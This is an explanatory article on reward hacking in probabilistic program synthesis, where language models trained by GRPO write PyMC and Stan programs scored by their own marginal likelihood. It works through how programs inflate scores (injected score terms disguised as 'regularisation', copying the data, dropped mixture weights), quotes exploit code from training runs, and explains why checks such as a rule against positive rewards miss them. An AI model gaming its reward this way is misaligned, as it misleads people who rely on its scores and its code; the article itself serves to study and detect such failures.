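# Reward hacking when a generated statistical model is scored by its own likelihood

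## What does it mean to score a generated model by its own likelihood?

A statistical model describes how data could have arisen, precisely enough to assign a probability to every possible dataset. Statisticians have mostly written these models by hand, but researchers have recently begun using language models to write them as short computer programs. A common way to score such a program is to run it on the data and compute the probability it assigns to them, with a higher probability giving a better score.

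A weakness of this arrangement is that the program computes its own score, and the common modelling languages do not ensure that this score is a probability. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to raise the score and found that it soon wrote some programs that did so without describing the data any better. To explain how this is possible, we start with what the score means when everything works, using a coin as an example.

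### A coin in three lines of code

On the definition that van de Meent, Paige and colleagues (2018), in *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming*, adopt, a probabilistic program is ordinary code with two additions: it can draw values at random, and it can condition those values on data. Their first worked example is a coin that may be biased. *Deep Probabilistic Programming Languages* (2018) uses the same coin to introduce Stan, one of the most widely used of these languages. In PyMC, a Python library for the same purpose, a model of three flips takes three lines:

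```
with pm.Model():
    p = pm.Uniform("p", 0, 1)
    pm.Bernoulli("y", p, observed=[1, 1, 0])
```

The first line opens a model. The second draws p, the coin's unknown chance of landing heads, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. The third is an observe statement, which adds the log probability of the recorded flips (heads, heads, tails), given p, to a running total.

*Paradoxes of Probabilistic Programming* (2021) explains an observe statement in terms of running the program many times. Each run draws a value of p, flips a simulated coin three times, and is kept only if the simulated flips match the recorded ones. This discards most of the runs, so practical systems keep every run and multiply its weight by the probability of a match. A run that drew p = 0.6 gets the weight 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144. The average weight over all runs is the fraction that would have been kept,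 which is the probability of the data under the program.

The *prior* is the starting distribution over the unknown quantity p, which is flat here. The *likelihood* is the probability of the data for a given p, which is p²(1 − p) for heads, heads, tails. The *marginal likelihood*, written Z(y) for data y, is the likelihood averaged over the prior, here 1/12. The *posterior* is the distribution over p after seeing the flips. By Bayes' rule, it equals the prior times the likelihood, divided by Z(y). Here that gives a density of 12p²(1 − p), which peaks at 2/3 and has a mean of 0.6.

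For a sequence with h heads among the three flips, the average is an integral with a known answer:

Z(y) = ∫₀¹ pʰ(1 − p)³⁻ʰ dp = h!(3 − h)!/4!

The sequence of three heads has probability 6/24, or 1/4, and so does the sequence of three tails. Each of the six mixed sequences has probability 2/24, or 1/12. For comparison, a second model treats the coin as known to be fair, so it has no unknown quantity and gives every sequence probability 1/8.

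| Outcome | Number of sequences | Z, unknown bias | log Z | Z, fair coin | log Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three equal flips | 2 | 1/4 each | −1.39 | 1/8 each | −2.08 |
| Mixed flips | 6 | 1/12 each | −2.48 | 1/8 each | −2.08 |
| Sum of Z over all eight | 8 | 1 | | 1 | |

The bottom row shows each program's total mass, M, which is the sum of Z(y) over every dataset that could have occurred. A program with M = 1 is normalised. Every true probability model must be normalised, because exactly one of the possible outcomes will happen. Both coin models are normalised over their eight outcomes.

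### Scores above zero

Modellers nearly always work with log Z, because the probability of a large dataset is a product of many small numbers and quickly becomes too small for a computer to store. Natural logarithms are measured in nats, and a difference of one nat is a factor of about 2.72 in probability. The unknown-bias program scores −2.48 nats on heads, heads, tails.

For data like coin flips, the score cannot exceed 0, because it is the log of a probability and no probability exceeds 1. A model scores 0 only if it assigns probability 1 to the observed data. For example, a model of a two-headed coin scores 0 on three heads and minus infinity on any other result. A score of +3 would require a probability of about 20, so no valid model can produce it.

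Scores for continuous data have no such ceiling. Any single height or temperature has probability zero under a smooth distribution, so the program reports a density, or probability per unit of measurement. The area under a density must be 1, but the density can be arbitrarily high at any point. A uniform distribution on the interval from 0 to 0.1 is valid and has density 10 throughout, which scores +2.30 nats per data point. Switching from millimetres to metres adds 6.9 nats for each measured length without changing the model. A positive score therefore doesn't prove that a model of measurements is faulty, although it would prove a fault in a model of coin flips.

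A deeper problem is that the density a program computes may have no proper statistical meaning. *Bayes Rule for Conditioning Probabilistic Programs* (Saad, 2026) reviews how the major languages (Stan, PyMC, Pyro and Gen) handle observations. They multiply whatever densities the program's statements supply, and the usual inference algorithms need only this product. Saad concludes that such a program is best read as defining an unnormalised quantity, which has a proper statistical meaning only in a restricted part of the language. Human modellers mostly stay within that part out of habit and training, but the languages don't require them to.

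### Why this number appeals

A simpler way to grade a model is to report its likelihood at the value of p that fits best, but this grade never penalizes flexibility. On heads, heads, tails, the best value is 2/3, which gives a likelihood of 4/27, or 0.148, against 0.125 for the fair coin. The flexible model can never score below the fair coin, because p can always be set to 1/2. Adding more adjustable parts would again give a score at least as high, so a search guided by this grade would drift towards increasingly complex programs.

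Averaging over p changes the result. For heads, heads, tails, the average includes values of p near 0 and near 1, which fit the data badly, so the flexible model's score falls from 0.148 to 0.083, below the fair coin's 0.125. For three heads, the flexible model wins by 0.25 to 0.125, because a biased coin explains those data better. Averaging penalizes extra flexibility without a separate term for complexity.

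*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) makes the case more generally. One example compares a straight line through the origin with a degree-100 polynomial, on data that lie on a line. Both can fit the data perfectly, but the line gets a much higher marginal likelihood because the polynomial spreads its probability over a huge range of wiggly datasets that did not occur. The paper also cites a 1991 analysis of Mercury's orbit. General relativity allows very few orbits, and Mercury's is one of them, so the theory scores far better than rivals that could have fitted almost any orbit.

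Lotfi and colleagues also show that the marginal likelihood breaks up into a chain of predictions, each data point forecast from the ones before it. The coin makes this concrete. Before any flips the unknown-bias model gives heads a chance of 1/2. After one head it gives a second head 2/3. After two heads it gives tails 1/4. The product is 1/12, the same value as before. A high score therefore means that the model kept predicting well as the data came in, and it takes only the data in hand to compute, with no need to set some aside for testing. (How far a high score predicts success on new data is another matter, and Lotfi and colleagues are sceptical.)

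All of this depends on every model having the same total probability to spread over the possible datasets. *Workflow Techniques for the Robust Use of Bayes Factors* (2021) explains that each model's curve over those datasets encloses an area of 1, so a model that covers many datasets must have a low curve over each of them. Lotfi and colleagues base their account of Occam's razor on the same fact. If a program could raise its curve in one place without lowering it anywhere else, flexibility would carry no penalty and comparing two scores would be meaningless.

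### From a grade to a training signal

The coin's integral has a closed-form solution, but most do not, and van de Meent and colleagues call this integral the "complicating crux" of Bayesian inference. An inference engine, the part of the software that runs the program and does the statistics, therefore estimates Z(y) by sampling. The simplest method draws values from the prior and averages the weights, as in the picture of surviving runs above. More elaborate methods concentrate the sampling on the values that contribute most to the integral. Automation is practical because the engine works on any program in the language, so whoever writes the model doesn't need to know how the fitting works.

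A prompt describes the data and asks for a statistical model. The language model writes one as a program, and the engine runs it on the data and returns log Z as the reward. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) recommends much the same approach for automated science, in which hypotheses are code that a machine can write and revise, and marginal likelihood measures how well a model's structure fits.

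The reward can be used to select among candidates. *Stochastic Summaries* (2026) describes a search over program structures for high marginal likelihood, and in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) a language model proposes programs and the engine estimates their marginal likelihood. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, rank programs by log marginal likelihood or by a cross-validated score and feed the best ones into the prompt for the next round. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, generates 1,024 or more programs and averages their predictions, weighting each program in proportion to its estimated Z. A program whose estimated log Z is ten nats higher than another's gets about 22,000 times the weight, and in Domke's opinion-polling example a single program received essentially all of it. One wrong score at the top of the list can therefore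 determine the whole answer, even though nobody has trained the language model to seek high scores.

Reinforcement learning goes further and changes the language model itself, making it more likely to generate programs like the high-scoring ones. Karwowski and colleagues used group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. GRPO samples a group of answers to one prompt, scores each, and subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. It then adjusts the model to make above-average answers more probable and below-average answers less probable. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out, an answer's value thus depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers sampled for that prompt.

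In their main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues drew a coin's bias uniformly between 0 and 1 for each prompt, flipped that coin three times, and scored every program written for the prompt on those same three flips. The unknown-bias program above therefore describes exactly how the data were generated, and no normalised program can score higher on average over many prompts.

### Reward hacking

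A system hacks its reward when it raises the measured score in a way that does not serve the score's purpose. A standard example is a boat in a racing game that spins in circles collecting power-ups and ignores the track. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition. It distinguishes the true reward, which is what the designer wants, from the proxy, which is what training optimises. The pair is hackable if one behaviour can score higher than another on the proxy but lower on the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the system may adopt any behaviour, including randomised ones, every proxy is hackable unless either reward is constant or the two rank all behaviours identically. The definition covers whether hacking is possible, but not how often a given training run will lead to it.

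*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) argues against relying on rewards calculated by a computer to be safer than human or machine judgement, even though there is no judge to flatter. A unit test or an answer checker measures one narrow thing, and hard optimisation exploits the difference between that and the goal. Training with reinforcement learning may also make reward hacking more common. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) reports a benchmark of reward hacking with tools on which DeepSeek-V3 exploited the scoring in 0.6% of cases and R1-Zero, a related model trained with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. The comparison covers one family of models and one set of tasks, so it is suggestive at best.

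In the synthesis loop, the proxy is the reported log Z and the goal is a good description of the data. The two can diverge in the usual ways, but also because the program being scored helps define its own score. When a language model writes code to pass someone else's tests, the answer and the grading are separate, so cheating requires tampering with the tests or writing code that recognises them. A probabilistic program is both the answer and the formula that turns the data into a grade. Karwowski and colleagues describe their set-up as a trusted mechanism that computes the score by running an untrusted program. Even if the engine has no bugs and the data are genuine, the result may not be a probability, because the language model being graded wrote the function that the engine evaluates.

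Suppose a GRPO group contains four programs, scored on the flips heads, heads, tails. One program describes a fair coin and the other three describe a coin with unknown bias. The fair-coin program gets a reward of −2.08 and the others get −2.48 each, so the fair-coin program is 0.30 above the average and training makes it a little more likely. Now suppose one of the other three has an extra line that adds 5 to its running total. Its reward becomes +2.52 and the group average rises to −1.13. The fair-coin program's reward is still −2.08, but that is now 0.95 below average. The update therefore makes the program with the extra line more likely and the other three less likely.

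Nothing in the loop would detect this fault, because the engine evaluates Z only at the observed dataset. Karwowski and colleagues define likelihood hacking as a failure of Z to sum (or integrate) to 1 over all possible datasets. Checking that sum takes eight runs of the program for three flips, but a hundred flips have about 10³⁰ possible datasets.

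## How can a program raise its score without fitting the data better?

Karwowski and colleagues state their formal definition of likelihood hacking for programs that take two kinds of input: the data to be explained, and other quantities the program may use freely, such as the number of flips or, in a regression, the predictor x. They call the second kind parameters. (These are fixed inputs, unlike the coin's unknown bias p, which the program averages over.) For parameter values ρ, the total mass is

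M(ρ) = ∫ Z(y; ρ) dy

with a sum in place of the integral for discrete data. The program likelihood hacks if M(ρ) differs from 1 for at least one ρ. Suppose a regression program adds 5x to its running total. Its total mass is e⁵ˣ, which equals 1 at x = 0 and about 148 at x = 1, so a check at x = 0 alone would miss the fault. Karwowski and colleagues count one bad setting as enough because a trained program writer can steer towards it.

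The definition doesn't depend on the author's purpose or on whether the score went up, so a program can meet it even if an honest statistician wrote it, or if it scores worse than it should.

### No joint distribution

A joint distribution assigns a probability to every combination of unknowns and data. For the coin, each combination is a bias and a sequence of flips. Summing the probabilities over the biases gives Z(y), and summing Z(y) over the sequences gives 1. Any program that defines a joint distribution therefore has M = 1.

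The converse also holds. For each possible dataset y, a program assigns non-negative weight to the values of its unknowns, and Z(y) is the total of that weight. These weights form a joint distribution over datasets and unknowns exactly when Z(y) sums to 1 over all possible datasets.

BUGS, an older modelling language, makes the joint distribution explicit. MultiBUGS's *BUGS model specification language* describes a model as a graph in which each quantity has one distribution given its parents, and the joint distribution is the product of these. Stan is more permissive and lets an author give the same variable two distributions, one after the other. According to *Statements*, a chapter of Stan's reference manual, this works even for models that don't describe how data arise.

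This is usually harmless because people mostly want the posterior, which is the weight divided by Z(y), so a constant factor in the weight cancels. But the factor remains in Z(y) itself, which the synthesis loop uses as the reward.

If M is finite and above zero, dividing Z(y) by M gives a true probability model. The reward then splits into two parts:

log Z(y) = log [Z(y)/M] + log M

The first part is the score the corrected model would have received. The second part, log M, is the same for every dataset, so it carries no information about the data. A hack raises the total score when log M is larger than the drop in the first part.

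### Adding to the score directly

The simplest way is to add a constant to the score. One of the four programs in the earlier group did this with an extra line that added 5, written in Stan as `target += 5;`. Adding a constant c multiplies Z(y) by eᶜ for every dataset, so M = eᶜ. The corrected model is the same as the original, so the score rises by c with no improvement in fit. One program from Karwowski and colleagues' training runs added a constant of 9.21 nats, which multiplies every probability by about 10,000.

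The added term can also depend on the unknowns, which makes it harder to recognise. If the rest of the program is normalised, M is then the average of e^(added term) over the prior. Karwowski and colleagues give the example of a regression whose slope β has a standard normal prior, with an extra line that adds

log(1 + exp(−10(|β| − 5)))

This line never subtracts from the score, though a reader might mistake it for regularisation, the practice of discouraging extreme values, because it resembles a mild penalty on steep slopes. It adds 50 nats when β = 0 and almost nothing when |β| is well above 5. Averaged over the prior, it gives log M ≈ 47.5. The corrected model is poor if the true slope is at all large, because it squeezes β into a narrow band around zero. Even then, the extra line raises the score unless the loss of fit exceeds 47.5 nats.

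### Adding densities instead of mixing them

Suppose each measurement comes from one of two groups with equal probability. Its correct density is half the first group's density plus half the second's. If a program omits the halves, the density integrates to 2, so M = 2 for one data point and 2ⁿ for n of them. On a hundred data points, the omission raises the log-likelihood by about 69 nats.

Karwowski and colleagues include such an addition operator in the small language they use for their proofs. In Stan, people often write mixtures by hand as explicit additions to the log density, and anyone who combines the two log densities but forgets to add log ½ to each makes the same error. The missing factor is a constant, so the posterior is still correct and the author may never notice.

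The two components can even be identical. Adding a coin flip's probability to itself doubles it, which raises the reward by 0.69 nats per flip without fitting the data any better.

### Observing the same data twice

Here are two lines that use the same flips twice:

```
pm.Bernoulli("y1", p, observed=data)
pm.Bernoulli("y2", p, observed=data)
```

Counting evidence twice sounds like an obvious way to inflate a score. For coin flips it does the opposite. The likelihood for h heads in three flips is now squared before the averaging:

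Z(y) = ∫₀¹ p²ʰ(1 − p)⁶⁻²ʰ dp = (2h)!(6 − 2h)!/7!

If a program counts each coin flip twice, three heads or three tails get a score of 1/7 instead of 1/4, and each mixed sequence gets 1/105 instead of 1/12. The scores of all eight sequences then add up to 2 × 1/7 + 6 × 1/105 = 12/35, or about 0.34, instead of 1. The reward for heads, heads, tails falls from −2.48 to −4.65. Counting discrete data twice can't raise the reward, because a probability is at most 1 and squaring it can't make it larger.

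The program is still wrong, and here its posterior is wrong too. It treats three flips as six, so after heads, heads, tails the standard deviation of p is 0.16 instead of 0.20. This is likelihood hacking under the definition, but reinforcement learning on log Z would make such programs less common.

Measurements behave differently, because a density can exceed 1. Take one measurement from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Squaring its density and integrating over all possible measurements gives

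M = ∫ N(y; μ, σ)² dy = 1/(2σ√π)

The result doesn't depend on μ, so averaging over an unknown μ leaves it unchanged. It exceeds 1 only when σ is below 1/(2√π), or about 0.28. With σ = 1, the second observation gives log M = −1.27 per data point, and with σ = 0.1 it gives +1.04.

The sign of log M therefore depends on the units. Suppose people's heights have a standard deviation of 7 centimetres. In metres, σ is 0.07 and M is 4.0 per person, so log M is +1.39 nats. In centimetres, σ is 7 and M is 0.04, so log M is −3.21 nats. An honest program's score also changes with the units, but its total mass stays at 1.

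Observing the data a second time can also be harmless. Karwowski and colleagues describe a program that observes the flips under a Bernoulli distribution and again under a Beta(1, 1) distribution. The Beta(1, 1) density is 1 everywhere, including at 0 and 1, so its log is zero and the extra line adds nothing to the score. Counting how often a program observes its data therefore doesn't show whether the program is normalised. This program's score was still inflated, but by a free score term.

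### Letting the data set the model's parameters

A program can also read the answer before predicting it:

```
pm.Bernoulli("y", p=data, observed=data)
```

This line sets the chance of heads to 1 if a flip came up heads and to 0 if it came up tails. Each observed flip then has probability 1, so each of the eight sequences gets Z = 1. That makes M = 8, and the reward is always log 1 = 0.

A valid model can score 0 on at most one sequence, but the copying program scores 0 on all eight because it assigns each one probability 1. Dividing these probabilities by their sum, M = 8, gives each sequence 1/8, which is the fair-coin model. The program's reward of 0 is therefore the fair coin's score of −2.08 plus log M, which is 2.08.

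Karwowski and colleagues show a less obvious version from training, a program that converts the flip to log odds, divides by the sum of two positive unknowns, and converts back. The log odds of a certain event are infinite and stay infinite when divided by a positive number, so the calculation returns the original flip. The two unknowns make the program look like a model with something to learn.

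A partial version sets p to the observed fraction of heads. The sequence heads, heads, tails then gets a likelihood of 4/27, and three heads gets 1. The total over all eight sequences is 2 × 1 + 6 × 4/27 = 26/9, or about 2.9. These are the best-fit likelihoods that averaging over p was supposed to replace, so the flexible model avoids the Occam's razor penalty that averaging would impose.

A program can get the same result as full copying by leaving the data out. With no observe statement, nothing enters the running total, so Z is 1 for every dataset and M is again 8. An empty model therefore scores higher than the correct one on every sequence of three flips.

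When the data are measurements, a program can copy them by centring a normal distribution on each observed value. With σ = 0.01, this gives every data point a density of 39.9, or 3.69 nats, whatever its value. Reducing σ raises the score without limit. M is infinite in this case, so no constant could correct the program.

### Why an impossible-reward rule is not enough

The coin example is simple enough that we can compare the mechanisms exactly. The averages below assume flips generated as in Karwowski and colleagues' main experiment, where all three flips match half the time.

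| Program | log Z, heads, heads, tails | log Z, three heads | Average log Z | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown bias | −2.48 | −1.39 | −1.94 | 1 |
| Same, plus a constant of 1 | −1.48 | −0.39 | −0.94 | 2.72 |
| Same, plus a constant of 5 | +2.52 | +3.61 | +3.06 | 148 |
| Each flip's probability added to itself | −0.41 | +0.69 | +0.14 | 8 |
| Flips observed twice | −4.65 | −1.95 | −3.30 | 0.34 |
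| p set to the observed flip | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 |

One safeguard for discrete data is to reject any program whose log Z is above 0. If the engine computes Z accurately, this rule never rejects a valid program. But it misses the constant of 1 and the copying program on every sequence, and it catches the doubled probabilities only when all three flips agree. Karwowski and colleagues report a program from training that would also pass, since it added log 4 (1.39 nats) and still had a reward of −0.51.

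The rule against rewards above 0 gets weaker as the dataset grows. A fair-coin model scores −69.3 on any hundred flips, so a program could add 69 nats to that score and stay below zero. In general, if no reward is above 0, every Z(y) is at most 1 and M is at most the number of possible datasets. The copying program reaches that limit, which is 8 for three flips and about 10³⁰ for a hundred. The rule can't be used for continuous measurements, because an honest model's log density can be above zero.

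Non-normalisation and reward inflation are therefore different properties. Karwowski and colleagues say that likelihood hacking does not necessarily raise the reward. The program that observes the flips twice and the copying program are both non-normalised, but the first loses reward, while the second gains it without ever producing an impossible number. In a training run, the share of non-normalised programs can differ a good deal from the share of suspiciously high rewards, so neither share can be used to estimate the other.

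### The same constructs in other languages

Karwowski and colleagues list at least one way of adding an unnormalised term in each of eight languages or language families. The main ones are these:

| Language | Construct | Use by a trusted author |
|---|---|---|
| PyMC | `pm.Potential`, custom log densities | Constraints, unusual priors and likelihoods |
| Stan | `target +=` | Censored data, mixtures, changes of variable |
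| Pyro | `pyro.factor` | Likelihoods computed by existing code |
| NumPyro | `numpyro.factor` | As in Pyro |
| Turing.jl | `@addlogprob!` | Custom likelihoods, rejected draws, expert priors |
| BUGS and JAGS | Zeros trick, ones trick | Distributions the language lacks |

The documentation openly describes what these constructs do. PyMC calls a Potential "an arbitrary term", and NumPyro's *Pyro Primitives* also uses "arbitrary" to describe `factor`. In the Pyro forum thread *How is model conditioned using pyro.sample in factor?*, an answer recommends `pyro.factor` when someone already has code for a "possibly non-normalized" likelihood that is awkward to wrap as a distribution. The Turing.jl documentation hosted by Engee uses `@addlogprob!` to add minus infinity to the log probability, which discards draws that break a rule. In a Julia forum thread, *Turing.jl*, a user wants to include experts'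 opinions about a distribution's median and 90th percentile, which the model can't observe in the ordinary way, and the answer is again `@addlogprob!`.

Some of these uses keep M at 1. For example, a mixture with the right weights is a true density, however it is written. Others don't. Two examples in PyMC's own documentation omit constants that don't affect the posterior but do change the score, and both count as likelihood hacking under the formal definition. The first gives an unknown maximum, uniform between 1 and 100, an extra term of log(1/maximum) to make large values less likely. The term lacks its normalising constant, so M is about 0.047 and the model scores 3.07 nats too low. The second writes out a normal likelihood by hand for three data points and omits the constant ½ log 2π from each. PyMC notes that an ordinary observed normal variable would give the same result, which is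 true of the posterior, but log Z is 2.76 nats too high, with M about 15.7.

The PyMC page also warns that a Potential has no effect when the program simulates data. A program with a Potential can therefore simulate data from one model and compute its score from another.

None of this requires a score statement, as BUGS shows. Perry de Valpine's reply to Russell (2022) in *missing data solution* explains the zeros trick, in which the author invents a data point equal to zero and declares that it follows a Poisson distribution. The log probability of a zero is minus the distribution's rate, so whatever the author puts into the rate is subtracted from the total log probability. *Specifying a new sampling distribution*, a page of BUGS techniques, recommends the trick for truncated distributions. It also gives the ones trick, in which the invented data are ones and each has a probability proportional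 to the desired likelihood. The page's example uses a scaling constant of 10,000 to keep those probabilities below 1, which lowers the score by 9.21 nats per data point.

Neither trick can raise the total, because the invented observations are discrete and a log probability is never above zero. A probability density can exceed 1, so inventing a continuous measurement can add to the score. For example, observing a made-up zero under a normal distribution with mean 0 and σ = 0.001 adds 5.99 nats, and the line looks like any other observe statement.

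Ordinary distribution statements can also inflate the score in Stan. Its manual notes that `log(beta) ~ normal(mu, sigma)` is legal for a positive unknown β but doesn't give β the intended lognormal distribution. The author must also add a correction for the change of variable, usually with `target +=`, so in this case the free score term repairs the model. Without the correction, the prior's total mass is e^(μ + σ²/2), which raises the score by 5.5 nats when μ = 5 and σ = 1.

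A Stan program can also raise its score by dropping constants. A distribution statement written with `~` drops terms that don't depend on the unknowns, while `target += normal_lpdf(...)` keeps them. For measurements with a known σ of 1, dropping these terms adds 0.92 nats per data point to the score of a valid model. Karwowski and colleagues had to switch this behaviour off when they scored Stan programs, because otherwise two ways of writing the same model would have earned different rewards.

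## What happened when language models were trained on this reward?

Karwowski and colleagues ran two training experiments. In the main one, a language model wrote PyMC programs for three coin flips. In the other, a larger model wrote Stan programs for linear regression. Both models produced programs with impossible scores, some of them almost immediately in the coin-flip experiment, but it is much less clear that either model learned to produce more of them.

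### The coin-flip runs

In the main experiment, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a small open-weight language model with about four billion parameters, to write the programs. At each step, they asked it for 800 programs, scored each program on the three flips for its prompt, and updated the model with GRPO. They did two runs with different random seeds, one for 29 steps and the other for 28. Their prompt listed `pm.Potential`, PyMC's free score term, among the constructs a program could use.

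They estimated log Z by sequential Monte Carlo, which draws a set of values, called particles, from the prior and moves them in stages towards values that explain the data, keeping track of their weights. Each estimate used 500 particles. Any reward above +20 nats counted as +20, which kept a single extreme score from dominating an update. Cheating could still earn much more than honest scoring, since honest scores on coin flips never exceed 0.

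### Summing over all eight outcomes

Because a non-normalised program can also score below 0, Karwowski and colleagues audited a sample of programs directly. They ran each program on all eight possible sequences, added up the eight values of Z to get the total mass M, and flagged the program if log M was more than 0.05 away from 0, which means M was outside the range of about 0.95 to 1.05.

The audit catches errors in both directions, so it would flag the program that copies the observed flips (log M = 2.08) and the one that observes them twice (log M = −1.07).

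Some tolerance is necessary because each Z is an estimate, but it means the audit can miss very small hacks. One program in a separate run added log(1 + e⁻³), or 0.049 nats, and stayed just under the threshold. A language model judge caught it by reading the code. The audit also takes a lot of computation, since each program needs eight rounds of estimation instead of one. The researchers checked only 5 to 10 programs at a time.

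### How many programs hacked the reward

The table gives the totals for both runs. A "working" program is one that compiled and ran, whether or not it was normalised.

| | First run | Second run |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 29 | 28 |
| Programs returned | 23,053 | 22,257 |
| Working programs | 17,522 | 17,042 |
| Reward above 0 | 64 (0.37%) | 42 (0.25%) |
| Reward at the +20 cap | 5 | 12 |
| Programs with `pm.Potential` | 804 (4.6%) | 606 (3.6%) |
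| Highest failure rate in any one audit | 12.5% | 20% |

Impossible rewards were rare, at about two per step in the first run and fewer in the second. Even if all 64 in the first run had reached the cap, they would have raised that run's average reward by only about 0.08 nats compared with the correct model. Someone watching the average would probably not have noticed them, but picking the highest-reward program from each step would often have selected one with an impossible reward.

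Karwowski and colleagues found an injected score term in every program that scored above +3 nats. They later ran a numerical check on 108 programs with positive rewards: the 106 in the table and one more from each run's interrupted last step. They found evidence of likelihood hacking in 86 of these, either directly or through a lower bound on the mass. The other 22 remained unresolved. For coin flips, a true log Z above 0 would prove likelihood hacking, but the reward is an estimate from 500 particles and can be positive even when the true value is not.

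Most programs with a free score term gained no impossible reward from it. At least 740 of the 804 in the first run, and at least 564 of the 606 in the second, scored 0 or less. The share of programs with `pm.Potential` therefore measures how often programs had an opportunity to hack the reward, and only a small part of that share gained an impossible reward.

### Three exploits and their arithmetic

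Karwowski and colleagues list ten patterns from the coin-flip runs, all of which use `pm.Potential` to add arbitrary terms to the score. They also show a program that copied the observed flip through a log-odds calculation, so adding such terms was not the language model's only fault.

One program with a free score term looks like an ordinary model of a biased coin. It draws the coin's log odds from a normal distribution with standard deviation 2, converts them to a probability p, and observes the flips. Then it adds a term with the label "regularisation":

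−10 log(|p − 0.5| + 10⁻⁶)

Like real regularisation, this term favours moderate values, here coins that are close to fair. But it favours them very strongly, adding −10 log(10⁻⁶), or 138 nats, at p = 0.5. It never subtracts anything, because |p − 0.5| is at most 0.5. Even for a two-headed coin it adds 6.9 nats, which alone is enough to lift the score for any three flips above 0.

Averaging over the prior gives log M ≈ 122.6. Nearly all of that mass comes from values of p within a few millionths of 0.5, so the corrected model is effectively a fair coin, which scores −2.08 on every sequence. The exact log Z is therefore about 120.5. An estimate from 500 particles could easily miss this narrow spike, but that hardly matters when the reward is capped at +20.

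Another program added 10 nats if p was close to 0.5 and otherwise subtracted 1,000, which removes all other values of p from the average. Its reward was +5.36. Three flips of a nearly fair coin contribute −2.08, so this rule must have contributed the remaining 7.44. That is 10 nats minus 2.56, which implies that about 8% of the prior lay inside the range that received the bonus. Discarding the other 92% lowered the reward by much less than the bonus raised it. The program describes the data worse on average than the unknown-bias model because it can no longer represent a biased coin.

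The remaining example is

−log(p + 10⁻⁶) − log(1 − p + 10⁻⁶)

Apart from the tiny constants, this term divides the likelihood by p(1 − p), the probability of one head followed by one tail, which in effect removes one head and one tail from the data. For heads, heads, tails, the likelihood p²(1 − p) becomes p. With a flat prior, Z rises from 1/12 to 1/2 and the reward from −2.48 to −0.69. For three heads there is no tail to remove, so the likelihood is still divided by 1 − p, which can be close to 0, and the reward rises from −1.39 to about +2.5. The reward rises much more with priors that favour extreme coins, and one program with this term scored +11.08. The same pattern appeared in three programs, across both runs, at steps 6 and 7.

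Inspecting the added term at a single value of the unknowns can miss the problem. Two of the ten patterns compared or combined several unknown quantities so that the term was about 0 at any one draw from the posterior, yet their rewards were +10.43 and +9.83. Karwowski and colleagues could see the inflation only by averaging over all the unknowns.

They describe names such as "regulariser" and "smoothness" as camouflage. These names could mislead a reviewer, but they are weak evidence that the model was trying to hide anything. Legitimate uses of `pm.Potential` often add a prior or a penalty, and a language model that has read such code would be likely to reuse its labels.

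### Regression in Stan

For the harder task, Karwowski and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a coding model with seven billion parameters, to write Stan programs directly. The data followed a straight line through the origin with an unknown slope β, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 2.3. Each program was fitted to eight data points and graded on eight others. Training ran for 200 steps. Each step combined 2 task descriptions with 8 system prompts and sampled 16 programs for each combination, or 256 in all.

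The reward in this experiment was a score on held-out data. For each test point (xᵢ, yᵢ), the evaluator computed

log Z(training data and the test point) − log Z(training data)

and averaged the eight results. For a normalised program, this difference is the log density that the fitted model gives to the new point. A constant that a program adds once cancels in the subtraction, so a hack has to add something that changes with each new point.

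The researchers also audited a small share of the programs. They held x fixed and checked whether the predictive density integrated to 1 over all real values of y. Checking one test point at a time made this practical, because each integral was over a single y.

An ideal forecaster who knew the true slope and noise would average about −2.25 nats per point on this task. The average reward was −2.86 when, at epoch 88, one program scored 1841.57. Its model block contained two operations:

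```
residual = y - beta * X;
target += sum(residual.^2);
```

A legitimate normal model subtracts a multiple of each squared residual, so a line that misses the data scores badly. This program adds the squares, so its score rises as the line moves away from the data. Nothing restrains β, and the true Z is infinite. The evaluator's result was finite only because it integrated β over a bounded range, and a wider range would have produced a higher score. The researchers list a reward ceiling of 50 among their settings. With that ceiling, the program would have earned 50 instead of 1841.57, and 50 is still far above any legitimate score.

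The same idea had already appeared in batches 10 and 28. A program in batch 66 multiplied the normal log density by a large negative constant, which also turns a poor fit into a high score.

A program from batch 120 can be traced to one of the eight system prompts. That prompt suggested that a "compact high-score pattern" could use unnormalised terms, and gave an example that scored y twice, under normal distributions with standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. Karwowski and colleagues say they made sure that the examples in the prompts contained no high-scoring hacks, and this example does lower the score, by about 1.03 nats per point. But the program in batch 120 differs from it only in multiplying the second term by β, which makes the combined score increase with the squared residual when β is below −0.25.

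They report a related case in PyMC, where Qwen3-4B was learning a regression with three predictors. At step 11 it wrote a program with an extra term, log σ − 1, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, under a comment about improving identifiability. The prior on σ was a half-Cauchy distribution, whose heavy tail gives it an infinite mean. The term multiplies the weight by σ/e, so M is also infinite. The line does not look extreme, and it raises the score only when the data favour a σ above 2.72.

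Training on the Stan task made the model's output repetitive but did not make the high-scoring hacks dominant. Eventually only about 5% of its programs were distinct, and most of these were correct regressions with ordinary scores. GRPO provides little training signal when nearly every program in a group is the same, and the mean reward levelled off. Karwowski and colleagues write that they were "unable to get the fine-tuning process to properly internalise" the hacks, even though the model kept finding them. They made about fifteen full or partial runs, including some experiments with clipping the reward, but did not try remedies such as replaying rare successes or rewarding diversity.

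They also measured the share of groups that contained at least one likelihood-hacking program, and fitted a straight line to it over the run. The slope was 0.068, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.138. For the share of reward that came from such programs, the slope was 0.014, with an interval from −0.007 to 0.036. Both intervals include zero, the first only just, so the data are compatible with a real increase or with none. The first measure is also generous, since one hack among 16 programs is enough to count the whole group.

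### Finding exploits and learning to prefer them

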